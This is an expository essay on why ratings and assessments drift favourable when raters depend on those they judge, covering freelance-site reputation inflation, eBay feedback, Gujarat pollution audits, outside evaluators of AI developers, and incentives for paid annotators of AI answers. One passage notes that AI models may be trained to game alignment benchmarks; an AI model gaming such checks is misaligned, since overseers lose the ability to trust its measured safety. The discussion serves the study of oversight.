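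To test for this, they needed a second measure of satisfaction with more stable standards, so they used the written comments. An employer has less reason to avoid writing a critical comment than giving a low score, because freelancers find it harder to dispute a comment's tone, the site doesn't average comments, and many future employers never read them.

The researchers trained a model to predict the star rating from the text, using only comments from the earliest quarter in their data, so its predictions reflected how many stars a given tone earned at that time. They applied it to the later comments. By the standards of that first quarter, the average score should have risen from 3.96 stars to 4.25, but it rose to 4.86. Happier employers account for about 0.29 of the 0.90-star increase. The other 67.7% of the increase is what the paper calls *reputation inflation*, meaning higher scores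 from raters who are no more satisfied.

A simpler check compares identical sentences from different years. In Filippas, Horton and Golden's 2020 version of *Reputation Inflation*, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The 2019 version matched 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from those two years and found that the later ones came with 0.11 more stars on average, about half of the total rise between the two years.

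The share of the rise due to lower standards is uncertain because the estimate depends on how the prediction model is built. When the researchers trained the model on a larger set of comments from later quarters, the estimate fell from 67.7% to 56.6%. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), also predicted scores from comments and attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise to lower standards. Differences between the models probably explain why the two versions' estimates differ. The abstract of the published paper (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), also titled *Reputation Inflation*, attributes "much of the observed increase" to inflation and gives no percentage.

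The researchers regard their estimates of inflation as minimums, because comments may have inflated too, with work that was once "good" now described as "great". But the estimates could also be too high. A model that reads comments imperfectly tends to predict scores close to the average in its training data, so it will miss part of any real improvement, which will then look like inflation. The private ratings don't have this problem.

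### What employers said in private

In April 2013 the site began asking employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project. It told them that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave a public score of three stars or less in the same period.

Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28.4% still gave four or more stars in public. Among those who answered "probably not", about 69% did. Across both groups, roughly half did. Employers almost never praised a freelancer privately after giving a bad public score. Careless rating would have produced mistakes in both directions, so the one-sided gap suggests that employers deliberately held back criticism.

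Public scores still carried some information. Based on the same figures, about 5% of the freelancers who received more than 4.75 stars had an employer who would not rehire them, compared with 15% overall. But Filippas and colleagues found that privately dissatisfied employers were far more likely to leave no public rating, so some criticism was missing from the scores.

In June 2014 the site replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. By February 2015 the average private score had fallen and the average public score had risen slightly, widening the gap between them by 3.5 percentage points. The same employers gave both scores for the same jobs, so better work cannot easily explain the rise in public scores.

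### Publishing the private scores

In March 2015, after ten months of collecting the numerical scores, the site announced that it would show each freelancer's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after every five new scores, so that freelancers could not tell which employer had given which score. Freelancers could now lose work because of low private scores, although employers remained nearly anonymous.

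Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the comments hardly changed. Relative to the scores predicted from the comments, private scores rose by about 0.07 points at once and then by another 0.011 points a month, or about 0.2 points in the first year. This is a small change on a ten-point scale, but at the same pace the average private score, which started at about 9.1, would reach the maximum in roughly seven years.

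The March 2015 change is the study's best evidence that reporting cost affects ratings, because the cost changed for a reason unrelated to any particular freelancer's work. But the site made the change for everyone at once, which left no unaffected freelancers for comparison. The comments partly make up for this because they were public both before and after the change. If the new scores had helped employers find better freelancers, the comments should have become more positive too.

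If employers had feared only retaliation, they should have kept scoring honestly in private, where they were nearly anonymous. Filippas and colleagues therefore conclude that guilt about damaging a freelancer's prospects was a large part of what deterred employers from giving low scores. They also mention the possibility that freelancers began telling employers how much the private scores mattered. In an earlier survey, 20% of the site's employers had said they felt pressure to leave better public feedback. The two explanations have different implications for design, because a site can forbid freelancers to lobby for higher scores but cannot easily stop employers from caring about how a low score affects a freelancer.

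### Why scores keep rising

If employers' reluctance to criticise stayed constant, it would inflate ratings but not make them keep rising. To explain the rise, the researchers argue that the harm a score does depends on the scores other freelancers receive. Suppose employers avoid freelancers in the bottom tenth of the ratings, which at first means those with two stars or fewer. Employers who don't want anyone to lose work will give disappointing freelancers three stars instead. Once twos are rare, freelancers with three stars are at the bottom and start to lose work, so considerate employers move up to four and eventually to five, the maximum.

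The formal model has only two ratings, good and bad. After receiving bad work, an employer can report it honestly or give a good rating anyway. The employer places some value on honesty, but a bad rating lowers the freelancer's future pay, and the employer bears part of that loss as guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. Employers differ in how large their share is, and they hide bad work when that share exceeds the value they place on honesty.

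For example, suppose half of all freelancers succeed at 80% of their jobs and the other half at 20%. A successful job is worth $100, a failed one is worth nothing, and freelancers earn what employers expect their work to be worth. If all employers rate honestly, a freelancer earns $68 after a good rating and $32 after a bad one, so a bad rating costs the freelancer $36. Now suppose every employer values honesty at $12 and also feels some fraction of the freelancer's loss. These fractions are spread evenly from zero to one. Employers who feel more than a third of the $36 loss would rather give bad work a good rating, so good ratings become more common.

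Good ratings become less impressive as they become more common. The market settles when half of employers hide bad work. A good rating then brings $56, so a bad one costs $24, and an employer who feels exactly half of that loss is indifferent between rating bad work honestly and lying about it. By this point 75% of ratings are good, although only 50% of jobs succeed. In the model, only employers who have just received bad work reconsider their policy, so ratings climb quickly at first and then level off. The freelance site's scores followed a similar path, and nearly half of their rise since early 2007 came in that year.

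The cost of a bad rating fell from $36 to $24 as rating inflation spread. This slows inflation, whereas in the verbal account low scores become more harmful and push ratings up further. Filippas and colleagues get closer to that account by adding disastrous jobs to their model, which only the weaker freelancers produce and which employers always report. When employers stop reporting ordinary failures, a bad rating becomes more likely to mean a disaster. If one in ten of the weaker freelancers' jobs is a disaster, the chance that a badly rated freelancer is one of the better ones falls from 20% when all employers are honest to zero when they report only disasters. Whether this widens the pay gap between good and bad ratings depends on the numbers, because good ratings also lose value. The upward drift in ratings is therefore better established than the claim that it reinforces itself.

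Raters may also learn from each other that five stars is the normal score. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* describes reviewers who start as newcomers, inflate their ratings for a time and later become veterans, and finds that newcomers are less prone to inflation. On the freelance site, though, scores from first-time employers rose over the years much as scores from experienced employers did, so habits picked up on the site can't fully explain the rise.

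Unlike prices, ratings have an upper limit, which here is five stars. Once most freelancers have the top score, even an employer who knows that ratings are inflated can't use them to tell freelancers apart. Filippas and colleagues estimated that the share of variation in scores unrelated to which freelancer did the job rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. This estimate assumes that freelancers' abilities varied as much in 2016 as in 2007. If that is roughly right, the scores had become much less useful for choosing between freelancers.

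### Removing the threat of retaliation

A field experiment on Airbnb by Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz tests fear more directly. Hosts and guests review each other, so a guest who criticises a host may worry about getting a bad review in return. In the experiment, Airbnb revealed both reviews at the same time, which made such retaliation impossible. According to Filippas and colleagues, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.5 percentage points; the 2020 version of their paper gives 1.2%. Fear of a retaliatory review therefore seems to explain little of the skew on Airbnb. The result fits the guilt explanation, since a guest who has stayed in someone's home may be reluctant to hurt them even when it is safe.

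eBay made a similar change to its whole market in 2008, when it stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied the effects. Ratings became more informative and buyers became more satisfied, but sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate. Klein and his co-authors conclude that the main benefit came from sellers behaving better. This complicates the use of average ratings as evidence. Cheaper criticism makes ratings more candid, which lowers the average, but it can also improve the service, which raises it. A small change in the average may therefore hide two larger effects.

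Reviewers may write differently when the people they criticise can reply, even if they never meet. Davide Proserpio and Georgios Zervas found that hotels received fewer but longer negative reviews after they began replying to reviews on a travel site. They attribute this to dissatisfied guests being less willing to post a short complaint they can't defend when the hotel is likely to examine it. Judith Chevalier, Yaniv Dover and Dina Mayzlin argue that replies instead encourage criticism by showing reviewers that someone is paying attention. A reply can make criticism both less comfortable and more worthwhile, so its overall effect may differ between sites.

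Making ratings easier or more rewarding to leave doesn't necessarily make it easier to criticise. *Harvesting Ratings* cites an experiment by Luís Cabral and Lingfang Li in which paying eBay buyers $1 to leave a rating reduced negative ratings by 22%. In the paper's own theoretical model, ratings can also become inflated even when buyers are sincere and withhold no criticism. A new seller with poor products can charge low prices at first, collect good ratings from buyers who feel they got a bargain, and then raise prices. Later customers will overestimate the products.

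### Silence as information on eBay

eBay shows each seller's percentage of positive feedback, which is the number of positive ratings divided by the total of positive and negative ones. Silent buyers don't count. Suppose one seller makes 100 sales and receives 98 positive and 2 negative ratings, while another makes 100 sales and receives 50 positive ratings and no others. The first seller scores 98% and the second a perfect 100%, even though half of the second seller's customers said nothing. Real scores are bunched near the top in just this way: the median seller has 100% positive feedback, and a seller at the tenth percentile still has 98.21%.

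Nosko and Tadelis used silence to build a measure of seller quality that buyers could not see. It divides a seller's positive ratings by all of their transactions, so the two sellers in the example would score 98% and 50%. People who had bought from sellers with higher scores were more likely to return to eBay. Nosko and Tadelis also gave better sellers priority in a controlled experiment, and they report that this was beneficial. Dellarocas and Wood had inferred hidden dissatisfaction from the pattern of ratings and silences. The link between sellers' scores and buyers' return to eBay is separate evidence that silence often means disappointment.

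The platform did this discounting for its users, who lacked the figures to do it themselves. Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, treats silence in the opposite way. According to Tadelis in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, if a seller praises a buyer who then leaves no feedback, Taobao automatically records a positive rating for the seller. If silent buyers are often unhappy, this rule will often give sellers positive ratings for sales that left the buyer unhappy.

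Silence is still an imperfect substitute for a complaint. Leaving feedback takes time, and Tadelis notes that the share of eBay buyers who did so fell from more than 80% in the early days to about 65% in 2016. Hui and colleagues found that buyers are more likely to rate a seller's earlier transactions than later ones, so a formula that treats all silence alike would be unfair to established sellers. They also found that when a well-regarded seller receives a negative rating, other buyers become more likely to leave feedback, especially if they were dissatisfied, so one complaint can bring out others that would have been withheld.

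### Rating a product instead of a person

Giving an AI model's answer a low score does not lose a freelancer work, and there is seldom anyone who can retaliate against the rater, so guilt and fear should matter much less than they do on a freelance site. Product reviews are a closer comparison, and Filippas and colleagues expect no inflation there because reviewers share none of the losses a bad review causes. Product ratings tend to have lower averages and a wider spread, and in some studies they fall over time. That fall is weak evidence for the theory because the keenest customers often buy first. People who rate AI answers may have other reasons to hold back criticism, including the effort of explaining a fault and the rules that decide their pay.

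The form of the rating also matters. In the paired comparisons used to train reward models, raters can't give every response a high rating. The US Army similarly lets senior officers rate at most half of their subordinates "most qualified". Both methods prevent the clustering at the top of the scale that made freelancers' scores so uninformative.

Star ratings and thumbs-up buttons have no such limit. A developer who relies on them can look for drift by checking whether the same written complaint comes with a higher score now than it did a year ago.

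## Auditors and evaluators who depend on those they assess

An auditor who reports a bad result can lose the client and part of next year's income, whereas employers on the freelance site risked little by giving a bad score. Companies choose and pay their own auditors in financial accounting, food safety and many other fields. Researchers can seldom measure how much this softens the reports, because they don't know what an honest audit would have found. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, solved this problem by having a second team repeat the auditors' measurements.

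### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. Ordinarily, the factory picks and pays a private audit firm. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the waste water and boiler fumes, and report the readings. Among the safeguards, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate.

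In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these safeguards achieved little. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and people in the trade said one could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. An audit firm known for leniency attracted clients and could undercut its rivals by skipping the sampling. An honest auditor spent more to find pollution and then risked losing the client by reporting it.

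The regulator knew the audits were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. This is an extreme form of discounting, in which the regulator was not misled by false reports but also made little use of true ones.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to place a random half of all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter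 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the colleges'. In 29% of cases, the auditor reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it, and many of these false readings were just under the limit. Under the new rules, the average gap was 50% to 70% smaller, at about 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations. False passes were 23 percentage points less common, at about 6%.

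Some of the gap under the old rules might not have been the auditors' fault. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. But factories under the new rules also knew the date and had more reason to clean up for it, and their gap was much smaller.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets. The same firms reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules, so the new rules did not simply attract more honest firms.

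The factories under the new rules then reduced their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Comparing only the auditors' reports would have suggested that the reform made pollution worse. After eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers badly, average ratings were a poor guide for the same reason.

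### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, fixed pay and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They added pay for accuracy a year later and present evidence that it improved reporting further. That evidence is weaker because it does not come from a random comparison, and by the second year auditors had also had time to learn that the colleges did return to repeat the measurements.

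Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the new rules, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to the factory and taking samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the numbers. The typical auditor could therefore have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the numbers.

They argue that each measure depended on the others to work. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe the auditor assigned to it. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors could win business by being known as lenient, despite the checks. And an auditor whose fee didn't cover the sampling would have a reason to skip it, no matter who assigned the auditor. This reasoning about incentives is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

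### Stock analysts who fall silent

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, stock analysts, who publish profit forecasts and advise investors which shares to buy, can stop assessing a company. Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien found in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage* (1997) that analysts tend to start covering companies they like and stop covering those they have come to dislike. If ten analysts follow a share and the four who dislike it stop publishing, the six remaining opinions are all favourable, even though nobody has written anything insincere.

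Optimism may help stock analysts' careers. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) compared analysts' forecasts with their later job moves. Accurate forecasters did better, but among equally accurate ones, the optimists were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own brokerage had underwritten, their job moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. The study was observational, so employers may have been rewarding something else that goes with optimism. Even so, the finding suggests that an assessor can face pressure from an employer as well as from the company under assessment.

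### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI developers have also begun to let outsiders assess them. Independent testers can examine a released model without permission, at some legal risk, but only the developer can show them unreleased models and internal records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from August to October 2026. It estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

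METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour, so a bias towards making Anthropic look safer would lead METR to underestimate the acceleration.

METR depends less on Anthropic for money than a Gujarat auditor does on the factory it audits. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (units of model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR acknowledges on its home page that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens.

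Evaluators depend even more on developers for access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally, and announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like" access. But Anthropic still decided what that access included. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Their agreement also included a check on how Anthropic allocated its computing power. Anthropic removed this check partway through, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026).

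Developers can also turn an evaluator away. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A refusal doesn't mean the tests would have gone badly. But if developers refuse more often when they expect a bad result, published evaluations will look too good as a group, much like the recommendations of analysts who keep covering a share.

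Anthropic could also redact any non-public information before METR published. METR could freely give its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

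METR's right to disclose the redactions matters because readers can't allow for missing evidence they don't know about. But even readers who know about the redactions can't correct for them as Diamond and Verrecchia's market maker does, because redactions made to protect trade secrets could remove reassuring evidence as easily as alarming evidence. METR adds that much of the material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have good reason to be less certain, but no clear reason to raise or lower their estimate.

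Evaluators are also not always in this position. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it noted.

A committee of the British Parliament tried to obtain the evidence redacted from METR's report on Anthropic. Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to provide the unredacted report but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in a reply of the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence.

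### Criticism from a dependent evaluator

METR criticised Anthropic twice in 2026, which would be unexpected if dependence on access worked like dependence on fees in Gujarat. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Three months later, METR began its eleven weeks at the company.

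The second criticism concerned Anthropic's August risk report. The company's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of the report said about this. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

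The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was, so readers could not correct for either. Readers of Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), for example, learned only that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

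An evaluator can depend on a company and still criticise it in public. One reason may be that METR's income doesn't come from the companies it assesses. Another is that Anthropic wants METR's involvement to reassure the public, and an evaluator that never objected would not be very reassuring. A factory in Gujarat, by contrast, needed only a report that the regulator would accept, so it gained nothing from its auditor's reputation for honesty.

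These two reviews are weak evidence that METR is free of pressure, though. They show the criticism METR published, but not anything it may have softened or decided not to pursue. Anthropic also chose which evaluator to admit.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent nor large enough to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. This concern is worth taking seriously because many employers on the freelance site apparently held back criticism out of consideration for the freelancer. The team was also small, equivalent to about two and a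 half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, so it could have missed things even if it felt free to report everything it found.

### Employees who leave

Employees often know more about a company's faults than outsiders do. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused or broke the promise could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring without signing, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

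OpenAI's contractual penalty for criticism by former staff is one of the clearest deterrents to reporting in AI oversight, because the company set it and it applied only to criticism. Outsiders who heard few complaints from former staff did not know that a contract might be the reason, so they could not adjust for it.

After the story appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. *Vox* then published company documents that contained such provisions and his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it was removing the clause from its exit papers.

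The clause may have deterred criticism even though OpenAI never used it, but how much is unknown. Public criticism of OpenAI increased that spring, but several of its safety researchers resigned at about the same time, which would have drawn criticism whatever their contracts said. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking developers not to enforce such agreements. Several signed anonymously, so some insiders evidently still thought it risky to speak out.

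### When nobody can repeat the measurement

The Gujarat reform relied on a quantity that two teams could measure with the same equipment about ten days apart. One pair of readings might differ by chance, but an auditor whose readings were consistently lower than the colleges' was probably understating them on purpose.

METR could not be checked in this way. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Leniency is harder to detect when honest evaluators can reach a wider range of results. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic could have made 1.4 the headline figure without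 reporting a false number, and a second evaluator who arrived at 2 could not have proved that the first was biased.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

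This makes pay for accuracy the hardest part of the reform to copy. Without a known true value, a fund could only reward evaluators for agreeing with each other, which they could do by all giving the expected answer. Random assignment and payment from a common fund don't require a true value, so regulators could introduce both for AI evaluators. But if Duflo and colleagues are right that the measures depend on each other, these two would achieve less without the checks. A common fund also wouldn't give evaluators access to a developer's internal records, which would require the developer's agreement or a law.

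Anyone can still check part of METR's evidence by rerunning public benchmarks on released models. For the confidential part, a developer could give the same data to a second team that hasn't seen the first team's answer. Comparing the two answers would show how much the conclusion depends on who does the analysis, though it would not reveal the true rate of acceleration.

Random assignment could reveal leniency without repeat measurements. If evaluators chosen by developers consistently reached more reassuring conclusions than evaluators assigned at random to similar models, the difference would be evidence of bias, whatever the true level of risk. Finding enough cases would be difficult. The Gujarat study included 473 factories, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. The comparison would therefore have to treat each model or safety question as a separate case,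 and it might take years.

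## Paid annotators and the rules that decide their pay

Developers pay people, usually called annotators, to rate AI answers, and often check their work by comparing their ratings with each other. Under this check, an annotator who notices a flaw that most people would miss may earn more by not reporting it.

### How developers buy ratings

A developer usually hires a vendor that recruits and manages the annotators. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a small six-week contract that costs about $500,000. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, annotators compare pairs of answers, and the vendor delivers the results in weekly batches. Annotators often rate each pair on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the developer may later reduce to a choice between A and B.

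Some annotators earn a fixed amount per task. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people recruited through the website Prolific earned £3, £5 or £8 per transcript depending on its length, with a top-up to the UK living wage of £12.71 an hour. Others earn money only for work the buyer accepts. The 40 outside annotators in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) worked on these terms, while their seven in-house colleagues received an hourly wage. The median hourly rate was $15 among 160 American data workers surveyed for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, whereas Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports hourly rates of $150 and more for specialists.

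An hourly wage removes the direct reward for rushing, but employers often time each task. For a *Guardian* article reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), Varsha Bansal interviewed ten people who rated Google's AI products through a contractor. One said her time per task had been cut from 30 minutes to 15 to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. A supervisor told another to "just get the numbers done". In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who had a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. A union helped run that survey, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer.

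Buyers can check the work by mixing in test questions with known answers, by giving the same task to several annotators, or by rejecting work and withholding payment. A rejection also costs the annotator future income. *Inter-Agent Influence* admitted only annotators with an approval rate of at least 99%, and *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) required 100%. Under a 99% rule, an annotator with a hundred past tasks becomes ineligible at the second rejection, which is a reason to avoid any verdict the buyer might dispute.

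Raters can also face pressure from colleagues when they disagree. When two of the Google raters gave different scores, they had to meet to resolve the difference. One rater told Bansal that, in practice, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Google replied that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

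Developers disclose little about this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give partial reasons, or none, for how developers choose annotators, check their work and combine their judgments. Most of what the public knows about pay and deadlines therefore comes from workers, who may take a risk by talking. Fortune (2025) reports that a team leader at Google's contractor accused the contractor's management of deleting internal posts about working conditions.

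### When a lone critic loses the bonus

Suppose three annotators check the same answer, and each gets a bonus if their verdict matches the majority. The answer has a subtle flaw, which each annotator notices with probability *q*. An annotator who notices the flaw can report it or pass the answer.

If the other two report honestly, a critic who reports the flaw matches the majority when at least one of them has also seen it, which has probability 1 − (1 − *q*)². A critic who passes the answer matches the majority when at least one of them has missed it, which has probability 1 − *q*². At *q* = 0.2, a critic wins the bonus 36% of the time by reporting the flaw and 96% of the time by passing the answer. Reporting pays better only if *q* is above one half.

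This assumes that annotators work separately, notice flaws independently, raise no false alarms, and care only about the bonus. It also assumes that an annotator who notices a flaw knows how subtle it is. Someone who can't tell should treat noticing it as a sign that others will too. If half of all flaws are obvious (*q* = 0.8) and half are very subtle (*q* = 0.1), about 89% of the flaws an annotator notices are obvious, and reporting them all pays better than reporting none. The annotators with a reason to hide subtle flaws are the experienced ones, who can tell the difference.

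Majority voting loses criticism even when every annotator is honest. With *q* at 0.2, at least one of the three annotators notices the flaw 49% of the time, but two or more notice it only 10% of the time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found a similar loss in real safety labels, where most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. The method was designed to find these objections and could not find items that a group considered safe but the majority had labelled unsafe, so the result doesn't show that the majority was too lenient overall.

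A bonus for agreeing with colleagues makes the loss of criticism worse, because annotators who expect others to keep quiet have even less reason to report a flaw. Suppose annotators notice a fairly obvious flaw 80% of the time, but each expects colleagues who notice it to report it only 60% of the time. Each annotator then expects a 48% chance that a given colleague will report the flaw, so passing the answer pays slightly better than reporting it.

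The same bonus discourages praise when most people miss a merit, such as the correctness of a proof that looks odd at first. It pushes annotators towards the common first impression, which for a single answer is usually approval. Paired comparisons have no such default. Suppose 20% of annotators notice the flaw in one of two answers (*q* = 0.2) and the rest choose at random. Each colleague then picks the sound answer 60% of the time, and an annotator who notices the flaw wins the bonus 84% of the time by picking the sound answer and 64% by picking the flawed one. But if the flawed answer is also longer or more confident, and those who miss the flaw prefer it 80% of the time, picking the sound answer wins the bonus 59% of the time and picking the flawed one 87%.

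It is not publicly known how many AI developers pay bonuses of this kind. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that buyers must remove annotators or labels that diverge in order to get high agreement scores. An annotator who fears removal faces much the same choice as one who wants the bonus.

### Experiments on pay and missed flaws

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, knew of no research on how annotators' motivation affects the quality of their labels in this kind of training. The closest experiment on pay is an older one on proofreading, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). Workers who could earn a bonus for good performance found an average of 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus. An unconditional bonus also helped, but workers offered it found 1.3 fewer typos when they knew their base pay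 was guaranteed, presumably because they no longer feared having their work rejected.

The threat of rejection therefore seems to have made people search harder, which counts against the idea that strict pay rules always suppress criticism. But everyone agrees on what a typo is, so a proofreader who reports one has no reason to fear that the buyer will side with colleagues who missed it.

More recent work on AI answers has tested ways of checking annotators' work rather than ways of paying them. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) had 90 people compare answers, with one of two kinds of test question mixed in. One kind looked like an ordinary task, and the other told the annotator which option to select. Annotators who got all the disguised questions right were clearly more accurate on the remaining tasks than those who did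 not. The questions that gave the answer separated good and bad annotators less well. The study measured overall accuracy, so it does not show whether the weaker annotators were too kind or just careless.

Hosking and colleagues measured the direction of annotators' errors but did not vary their pay. They compared annotators' reports of flaws with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. Annotators reported factual errors at a rate about 16 percentage points lower than the checks found. The shortfall was about 22 points for answers written in an assertive tone and about 5 for cautious answers. Earlier in the study, annotators recruited in the same way had passed a basic attention check more than 97% of the time, by marking down answers that belonged to a different question. Annotators can evidently pay attention and still miss factual errors, probably because checking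 facts takes much more work than noticing an irrelevant answer.

Time pressure should make this worse. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement, warns that flat rates reward speed and that tight deadlines lead to superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. A buyer who relies on agreement might then think quality is improving while the checking gets worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), overloaded evaluators relied on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and over time came to accept speculative content as "good enough". Their judgments became more lenient, but the study had no comparison group with a lighter workload.

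There is little direct evidence that pay rules make AI labels too favourable. None of these experiments randomly assigned pay rules to people judging AI answers and then counted the flaws they did not report. The case rests on the incentive calculation, workers' accounts, and the finding that annotators miss factual errors, whatever the cause.

### Favourable or merely inconsistent

Careless ratings are not necessarily favourable. If annotators choose at random in a third of comparisons, the measured differences between answers all shrink by roughly the same proportion, so accuracy and flattery keep about the same relative weight. But accuracy loses relative weight if annotators overlook factual errors more often than tone or length.

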